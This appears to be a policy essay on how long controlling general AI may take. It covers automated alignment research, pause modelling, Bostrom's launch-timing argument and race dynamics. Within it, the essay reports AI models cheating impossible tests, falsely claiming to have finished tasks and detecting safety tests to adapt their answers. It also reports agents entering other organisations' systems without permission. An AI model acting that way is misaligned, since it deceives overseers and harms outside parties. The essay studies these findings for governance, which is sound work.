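The reference site Longterm Wiki estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy. The technical group had grown by about 21% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles its size every 3.6 years. Philanthropists gave the field between $110 million and $130 million in 2024.

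Lynch reports $581.7 billion of corporate investment in AI for 2025, between 4,500 and 5,300 times the philanthropic money, but this ratio exaggerates the imbalance between capability research and safety research. The investment figure includes data centres and ordinary products as well as research on better models, and the philanthropic figure leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety. If they spent $2 billion, to take an invented figure, the ratio would fall to about 270, which is still a large imbalance.

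Headcounts have a similar weakness, because it is often unclear who belongs in which group. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. The numbers can also change quickly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in late 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. One company's decision involved as many people as a sixth of the technical field in 2025. Not all of them will do control research, though, and newcomers help more with work that can be divided among people than with steps that must be done in sequence.

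### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, the number of human researchers would matter much less. This was Superalignment's main idea, and Anthropic tested versions of it in 2026.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first test, in which nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak model as its teacher. This setup was a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it could have with perfect teaching. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

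Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks that the agents had not worked on, but only 0.47 on programming tasks. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in its real training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic tried only one method and measured the result in a simple way, so better methods might do well, but in this test a nearly perfect score on small models did not predict success on a large one.

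Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a larger study, published in August. It covered ten kinds of failure: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. For each one the procedure was as follows:

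1. Four AI agents survey the published research.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods. Each describes its method in a short paper before it sees any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or imitate a stronger model.
4. An approved method trains a small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and disqualifies the method if the model has become noticeably worse at general tasks.
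6. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a benchmark closes three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 100%, 100% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 22%, whereas an ordinary average would give 67%.

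The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to each spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

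The contest favored the agents. The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic's published summary makes the difference look even larger. In it, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of several people's proposals. The best automated method did only 20% better than the best human one, according to the same summary. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

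A smaller experiment in the same paper may matter more for R. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is a small example of a weaker system helping to align a stronger one, which the plans for control in stages require. The stronger model was only slightly more capable, however, and had already received some alignment training.

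Both studies are good evidence that AI can do much of the divisible work, at least for failures that people can already measure. They provide less evidence about the serial steps. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and some failures may appear only when a system works for days. At half an hour of training per attempt, five agents can make 150 attempts in 15 hours of training. If each attempt took a week, they would need 30 weeks. Running all 150 at once would take one week, but the agents could not use the results of one attempt to improve another.

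Anthropic's alignment researchers concluded from the first study that the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues think this is where automation is least trustworthy. Training teaches AI systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots, which brings back the problem of ten studies that depend on one theory. In the August study, the monitoring model caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

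AI may also speed up safety research less than it speeds up capability research. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. He gives no details, so the finding deserves little weight for now, but similar results are worth watching for.

### Better behaviour, less readable reasoning

Ordinary alignment training has improved too. Huxiu's *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic taught models the principles behind good behaviour before the usual alignment training. In situations new to the models, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one experiment and from 54% to 7% in another. In a different study, the conventional method reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%, while training that included ethical reasons reduced it to 3%. Anthropic produced these results about its own methods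 and told investors that its safety research has commercial value, so independent replication would be very useful.

OpenAI reported similar progress. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the rate of misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's internal computer-use tests fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra.

System cards, the documents in which companies publish test results for new models, also contain less encouraging figures. Bowkis and colleagues cite two from spring 2026. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Users would see far lower rates, because few real tasks are impossible. But Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behaviour seems to get worse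 as tasks get harder, and people will want to give general AI their hardest tasks.

A safety test would mean more if researchers could see why a model behaved well. Interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the calculations inside the network, and they can already find and change some simple tendencies. In the August study, the agents treated sycophancy partly by adjusting a model's internal representations, and compliance with harmful requests partly by editing a pattern in the network that governs refusal. Recognising a concealed plan would be much harder, and 苗 reports that cataloguing the concepts inside a large model takes enormous amounts of compute.

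Developers have relied more on an easier method, reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether a model can evade oversight. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra sometimes recognised it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly, though it still has trouble hiding its reasoning on complex tasks. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also drew attention to the problem. In December the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

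Suppose that Astra recognised 60% of the situations in OpenAI's test as tests and behaved perfectly in all of them. An overall rate of 3.4% would then mean a rate of 8.5% in the situations it took to be real. That would still be better than 18.8%, but a much smaller improvement than it appears.

Automated research depends on readable reasoning too. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating in the August study, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. If chains of thought become unreadable before interpretability can replace them, R could grow even while test scores improve.

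### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases, most of which began in cybersecurity tests. 苗 doubts that the models escaped deliberately, and attributes most of the cases to faults in how companies had isolated their test environments.

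If that is right, the incidents are mainly evidence about containment, which is only one part of control. This explanation is more hopeful than a model repeatedly trying to get out, because engineers know how to repair a badly isolated test environment. However, people would fall back on containment if alignment failed, and four well-funded companies got it wrong with systems that are not yet general AI.

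The delays are perhaps more worrying, because people can't correct or stop something they haven't noticed. Google disclosed in September what its model had done in May, and only after a newspaper asked. When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs, it found that its models had entered three organisations' systems. That is about one organisation per 47,000 runs, and at that rate ten million runs would affect about 200.

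A simple count of incidents can't show whether control is improving. Companies are running more agents on harder tasks and looking more carefully at what they do, which would raise the count even if each agent had become safer. Attribution is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware lists Canadian government systems among those that OpenAI's models compromised, but KTVU quotes evaluators at Transluce, who did not confidently attribute the attempts on a Canadian government website to OpenAI. Confirmed incidents per million hours of agent work would be a useful measure, but companies would have to report both the incidents and the hours.

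OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports both sides. Its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behaviour, and OpenAI acted on them before release, which is how a safety process should work. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model so far less than a month earlier, and whatever made that model behave better was not enough for its immediate successor.

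### Three ways to read the evidence

Optimists can point to a steady supply of methods that work, and to the low cost of finding more. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and added that the company would stop if it came to think otherwise. If the optimists are right, control is mostly engineering, S is small, automated researchers do most of the remaining work, and R could be less than ten years. The best evidence for this view would be a method developed on one generation of models that works, without adjustment, on a much stronger one, including on failures that nobody had a benchmark for. A falling rate of confirmed incidents while agents become more capable would also help.

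Pessimists reply that all the measured progress concerns failures that people can already recognise. Some of them run AI companies. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits to capability until methods for understanding and monitoring models have improved. On this view, R is several decades, and for superintelligence the research may never end. The pessimists would gain support if models' behaviour kept improving in tests but not in use, or if chains of thought became useless for monitoring and nothing replaced them. It would be stronger evidence if a system passed a thorough safety review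 and then failed in a way that no reviewer had considered.

The agnostic reading is that nobody can yet give a useful central estimate, because the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose we apply Davidson's rule for general AI to research on controlling it, and assume that serious work began in 2016 and has gone ten years without success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in the next twenty years is 6%. With 1/50 it is 25%, and with 1/10 it is 51%. Past research projects give some guidance on which value to choose for building a technology, but there are few good precedents for controlling something more capable than its makers. The rule also assumes that people will recognise success when it comes. The agnostic reading will remain the right one as long as test scores conflict with behaviour in real use, or careful reviewers of the same evidence reach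 very different conclusions about the risk.

At present the agnostic reading fits the evidence best. The optimists have the better case on failures that people can define and measure, where automated researchers have made progress in days, but this part of the problem was always likely to be the quickest to solve. Legislators should therefore distrust any single date and plan for values of R from under ten years to several decades.

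Governments could pay for experiments that would narrow this range. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a collection of alignment research while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. If reviewers found nearly all the errors, and kept doing so as the AI that hid them became more capable, people would have a reason to trust automated research with the harder parts of the problem. If the share they found kept falling, a growing number of successful studies would be a poor guide to how much of R was left.

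## Comparing the time to build with the time to control

General AI is a greater concern if it arrives before people can control it, whether that happens soon or in the distant future. Legislators therefore need to know whether general AI or the ability to control it is likely to come first, as well as when each will come.

### A model of which comes first

Nobody knows either date, so the comparison has to use probabilities. The model below is an illustration, and its medians are round numbers rather than estimates. The median time to creation is c, and the median time to control is k. The model assumes that reaching one doesn't affect when the other is reached, and that the chance of reaching each in the coming year stays the same until it is reached. Statisticians call such durations exponential. If the median is 20 years, the chance of waiting more than 20 years is 50%, more than 40 years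 is 25%, and more than t years is 2^(−t/20).

At any moment, the chance that control is about to arrive is proportional to 1/k, and the chance that general AI is about to arrive is proportional to 1/c. The probability that control comes first is therefore

(1/k) / (1/k + 1/c) = c/(c + k).

If the median time is 20 years to create general AI and 40 years to control it, the chance that control comes first is 33%. Medians of 4 and 8 years give the same chance, because it depends only on their ratio. But the length of the dangerous period depends on the medians themselves. If general AI comes first, the median wait from then until control is still the full 40 years in the slower case and 8 in the faster one.

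Now suppose that governments stop work on creation for d years while control research continues:

1. The chance that control does not arrive during the pause is 2^(−d/k).
2. If it does not arrive, the contest resumes as if from the beginning, and general AI comes first with probability k/(c + k).
3. Control therefore comes first with probability 1 − 2^(−d/k) × k/(c + k).

| Median time to creation and to control | No pause | 2-year pause | 5-year pause | 10-year pause |
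|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 years | 33% | 36% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 and 8 years | 33% | 44% | 57% | 72% |
| 20 and 10 years | 67% | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| 4 and 40 years | 9% | 12% | 17% | 24% |

A short pause helps much more if control is close. Two years would achieve little if control is many decades away, so people who expect that, and who often argue hardest for a pause, should ask for a much longer one. To raise the chance that control comes first from 33% to 50%, the pause would have to last 3.3 years if the median times to build and control are 4 and 8 years, and 16.6 years if they are 20 and 40. Halving the median time to control would also raise the chance to 50%, without a pause. A legislator should therefore compare the cost of a pause with the cost of faster control research.

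### Where the model is too simple

The chance of success is unlikely to be the same every year. If control research consists of serial steps, it can't succeed in its first year but may be almost certain to succeed in its last. Suppose the research takes exactly 12 years and the median time to creation is 4 years. Control then comes first 12.5% of the time, and a two-year pause raises this only to 18%. If researchers have already completed 11 of the 12 years, control comes first 84% of the time, and a one-year pause makes it certain. How much a pause helps therefore depends on how much work is left, which is hard to know in advance.

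The two durations also affect each other. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the median time to build general AI falls from 20 years to 10, the median time to control it falls from 40 to 20, and the chance that control comes first stays at 33%. If AI doubles only the speed of capability research, the medians become 10 and 40, and the chance falls to 20%. The most useful thing to measure is therefore how much AI speeds up control research compared with capability research.

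Control research may also need advanced systems to study. In the extreme case, researchers can't begin the decisive work until general AI exists, so pausing before then would achieve nothing. A pause between building the system and deploying it could still help a great deal. If the remaining work would take a median of two years, delaying deployment by two years would give a 50% chance of finishing in time. But safety during those years would depend on containing the system, and four companies failed to contain much weaker systems in 2026.

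Finally, some developers may not pause. If the leading developer stops for two years but a rival is only six months behind, general AI arrives at most six months later. With medians of 4 and 8 years, the chance that control comes first then rises to 36% instead of 44%. Developers might also stockpile chips and ideas during a pause, and if they used these to make up one of the two lost years, the chance would be 39%. It would also be 39% if everyone stopped for two years but control research ran at half speed, perhaps because the pause cut researchers off from new models.

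### Bostrom's argument for a short, late pause

These calculations assume that delay does no harm, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would die because of it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

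The argument takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom leaves that view for later work, although his earlier writing on the risk of extinction relied on it.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when

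(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

i.e. when x is below 97%. The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, so a second calculation asks how long to wait. Safety progress of 10% a year means that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Let P be the present risk and λ the rate at which research reduces it, which is 0.105 for progress of 10% a year. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best time to launch then follows from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer:

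1. Research lowers the risk at a rate of λP a year.
2. Meanwhile, people die at the rate m₀. A fraction 1 − P of them would have survived the launch, so the loss is m₀(1 − P).
3. People also live a little more of their ordinary lives. Measured against a life of 1,400 years, this is worth m₁.
4. Waiting is worthwhile as long as λP + m₁ is greater than m₀(1 − P). The two are equal when P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

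With progress of 10% a year, this gives a risk of 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die who could otherwise have had the long life. The table shows two rows of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and adds the risk at launch, calculated from the formula.

| Safety progress | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Risk at launch, if waiting is worthwhile |
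|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 18.6% |
| 50% a year | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |

Faster progress shortens the wait before launch when the initial risk is high, because the research is finished sooner, but it can lengthen the wait when the initial risk is low, because each month of research achieves more. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching at a very high risk looks better. With progress of 1% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to 69%.

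Bostrom also tests how the best wait before launch changes with the value people place on future years. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic version. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each later year 3% less than the one before. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. If people also care less about extra years the more they already have, it is 8.4 years. These assumptions affect the best wait much less than the initial risk and the speed of safety progress, neither of which anyone can measure well.

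### Why the pause should come late

The more elaborate versions of the model drop the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system, because they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with their research. In his main scenarios, this research removes risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after general AI becomes available, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that.

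With these numbers, the risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years after general AI becomes available. Over an equal period before then, at a rate of 5% a year, it would fall by only about 6%. If general AI is five years away, the best pause after it arrives is 1.3 years if the risk today is 50%, or 2.2 years if the risk is 80%.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can shorten the period before general AI arrives. If it would normally arrive after ten years and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan is to build it at once, then wait 1.3 years before launching it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

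A fixed pause is also worse than one that depends on tests. In another version, nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. In the scenario with five years until general AI, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In a different scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Both results are better by Bostrom's measure, because developers launch a system sooner if it passes and hold it back if it fails. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on them.

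The advice to hurry assumes that research would reduce the risk quickly once general AI arrived. There is some evidence that researchers can learn things from real systems that they can't learn from small ones. For example, in Anthropic's first test of automated researchers, the best training method did not carry over from small models to a large one. However, this shows only that researchers need to test on the real system, not that they would make rapid progress once they had it. If research after the arrival of general AI removed only 5% of the risk a year, there would be no special reason to build it quickly.

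Hurrying towards general AI also leaves less time for other preparations. A law that takes eight years can't be ready for a launch 1.3 years from now. The calculation doesn't include the time needed to prepare governance, so a legislator would have to add it.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they needed it. Research might move to less cooperative countries or, if the rules exempted national security, into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. A pause meant to be brief could become permanent. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully and specify in advance how it will end, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is.

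### Objections to the calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström responded angrily in *Full speed ahead!* He accepts that aligned superintelligence might greatly extend people's lives, but objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and counts people's well-being rather than their preferences. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

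Bostrom answered readers who raised similar points in the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He thinks governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He agreed that people's concern for their children is a reason to wait, but noted that they also care about their parents, who would benefit from haste. He answered the question of who should decide by comparing his analysis to advice for a patient, who still makes the final choice. He also denied that the 97% figure describes an acceptable risk, since it is only the point where life expectancy stops rising.

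Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will take as advice. Bostrom does state that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself. But the restriction largely determines the best time to launch. An earlier model by Binder instead maximises humanity's chance of survival, and waiting matters only because something else might destroy humanity first. If the yearly risk of that is 0.1%, and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk reaches 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's basic model. Starting from 20%, it takes 29 years instead of eight months.

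Even a little concern for future generations can make the best wait before launch much longer. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to protect their descendants. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait then rises from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 18.6%.

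People alive today would also disagree about when to launch. In the same formula, with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left almost 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and suggests that giving priority to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less to lose. But using an average can make a launch look worthwhile even when it is bad for most people. If only one person in ten received the treatments, average life expectancy would rise to 176 years after a successful launch, and the simplest calculation would favour launching at any risk below 77%, even though the other nine would face that risk without benefiting.

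The formula also overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. It assumes an average of 40 remaining years of life, which gives a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths. But 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, about 0.76% of the world's population. The present rate is lower because most people are fairly young and will die much later. At that rate, and with progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 18.6%. The error shrinks over a wait of several decades, as the people alive today grow old, but it is large over the few years that matter most in Bostrom's results.

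Advocates of a pause should still answer his paper's point that a delay would also lead to deaths. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a two-year delay would lead to about 124 million deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 1.5% chance of killing everyone alive. Someone who thinks two more years would reduce the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points should favour the delay, even if they count only people alive today. The 124 million figure is also an upper limit, because no treatment could reach everyone at once.

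### What competition does to caution

Real developers have rivals, unlike the developer in Bostrom's model, which can wait as long as it likes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each choose how careful to be, where more care means slower progress. The winning team's level of safety, s, is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

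With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The leader is ahead by an amount Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only if its own safety is below s − Δ.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. If it overtakes, it can expect almost s − Δ.
3. It therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e.
4. To stay ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

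Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, on a scale where giving up all safety gains a team 1. If e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, the chance is 60%, and if e is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. The leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger or when the rivals would mind losing to each other less.

Teams can face a higher risk of disaster when they know each other's capabilities. If two teams have capabilities drawn at random from 0 to 1 and e is 1, the chance of disaster averages 67% when each knows the other's capability and 50% when neither knows even its own. With five teams, the figures are 83% and 80%. A team that knows the race is close cuts safety further than one that has to guess. This is a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how close the competitors are, but not a reason to withhold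 how safe their systems are.

The percentages have no meaning outside the model, which assumes that one team wins everything and that any added safety slows development. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, and a company that causes a disaster short of extinction may lose customers or face prosecution. The comparison between cases is still useful because it suggests that agreements to share the benefits of general AI could make developers more careful by lowering e, and that a developer with a small lead cannot be expected to pause for long by itself.

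Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in 2026. He finds a pause by the front-runner, using its lead, relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, so the 1.3-year pause he finds best would need cooperation. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would raise the risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and a ban that outlasts its purpose. An international prohibition could cover every developer if inspectors could verify it, but it would be even harder to end. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

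### Whether anyone can buy the time

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic delayed training its latest model over safety concerns and pushed its next model to January. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to continue, so competition does not rule out every delay.

However, these delays were short, and each company decided on its own. If the median time is 4 years to build general AI and 8 years to control it, a two-month stop by all developers would raise the chance that control comes first from 33% to 34%. If only one developer stopped, the gain would be smaller. Shelving a release also does not necessarily slow the creation of general AI, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR judged, it could stop for six months of every year and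 still progress as fast as it used to.

Amodei has proposed slowing development to gain an extra year or two, and OpenAI has backed Anthropic's call. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" also calls for a slower pace. In the two-duration model with medians of 4 and 8 years, one extra year raises the chance that control comes first from 33% to 39%, and two years raise it to 44%. With medians of 20 and 40 years, the chance rises only to 34% to 36%. The proposal is therefore most useful to people who expect both general AI and control soon. The delay would be about as long as the pause Bostrom favours, but he would place all of it after general AI becomes available, whereas a slower pace would spread some of it over the years before.

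The leaders' agreement is encouraging, since in the race model the leader is careless only because it expects the others to overtake. But companies can say that everyone should slow down without giving anything up, until one of them has to stop first. OpenAI did not keep its promise of computing power for its Superalignment team, which shows how unreliable a vague commitment can be. A credible agreement would specify which training runs must stop and for how long, let outsiders check the data centres, and include every developer close enough to take the lead. It would also have to keep control researchers working on the most advanced models, because pausing their work too would bring control no closer.

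## Deciding what governance must start early

Most laws take longer than a year or two to put in place, so governments can't count on a pause of that length to make up for a late start. They have to choose which measures to begin before anyone knows when general AI will arrive, and which to leave until its form is clearer.

### Aliens and Mars

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the prospect of general AI to an email from a superior alien civilisation warning that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years (retold in Time's *Stuart Russell*). Humanity replies automatically that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

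In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. In a longer quotation in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), he says that Mars might be overcrowded in hundreds of years, but that it is "just not productive to work on that right now". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports that he considered lost jobs a much more serious problem and thought the talk of evil AI was hiding it.

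The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden was nearly as sceptical. In Oxford University Press's interview *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she said that computers could equal human intelligence in principle but probably never would, because the project was too difficult and expensive. The World Economic Forum's *In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (2018) groups her with Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, among those who thought human-level AI might be possible in the distant future but that it was far too early to worry about it. Boden thought other dangers of AI already deserved attention, however.

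The two sides disagree about four things:

- How soon general AI could arrive. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, while Russell's aliens come within fifty.
- How long preparation takes. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argues that the right time to worry depends on this as well as on the date of the danger. Ng's comparison leaves it out.
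- Whether work done now would help. Ng thinks it would not.
- How much warning there will be. Etzioni expects clear signs, while Russell recalls how suddenly the idea of the nuclear chain reaction followed Rutherford's denial.

Ng's dates look much less plausible than they did. Boden said in 2016 that most AI researchers had given up on a single, integrated intelligence, and that building one would take a complete theory of human psychology. Despite the expense, companies have since built models that do a wide range of cognitive work without such a theory. The last steps may still prove too hard, but "hundreds of years" would now put general AI later than even the most distant central forecast, 2116. Russell also objects to Ng's Mars comparison because nobody is filling Mars with people, whereas companies already spend enormous sums on more capable AI. He thinks a fairer comparison would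 be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

Russell's story doesn't show by itself that work must begin today. If preparing for the aliens took 24 years, humanity could wait another 6 to 26 years before starting. Russell gives the missing reason in another comparison. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start work at once, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. This answers the objection that the danger is too distant, but it doesn't answer Ng's claim that early work achieves little, because engineers know what an asteroid is and could start designing a way to deflect it.

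Etzioni's position depends more on having advance warning. In 2016 he surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence, and 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away, which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that Russell had given that answer himself, and that by the same reasoning people should ignore climate change.

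In 2020 Etzioni proposed watching for early signs of general AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni* gives as examples fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test. He thought AI would pass the full Turing test too late for it to serve as a warning. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* objects that, by his own account, general AI would be close once these signs appeared, while preparation might take many years.

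That objection is sound, and canaries are also less useful if governments haven't decided how to respond to them. When GPT-4 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2024, no government had decided beforehand whether that would count as a warning or what to do about it, though the test was probably easier than the one Etzioni had in mind. Even with a plan, a warning helps only with measures that can be completed in the time it gives.

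### The Collingridge dilemma

Ng's doubt about early work has a serious basis in the study of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty that now bears his name. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Society could control a technology while it is new but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

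*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why the two problems follow one another. The effects of a technology depend on how people use it, so nobody can observe most of them until it is widespread. By then, companies and customers depend on it and resist changes. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments began to require cleaner ones.

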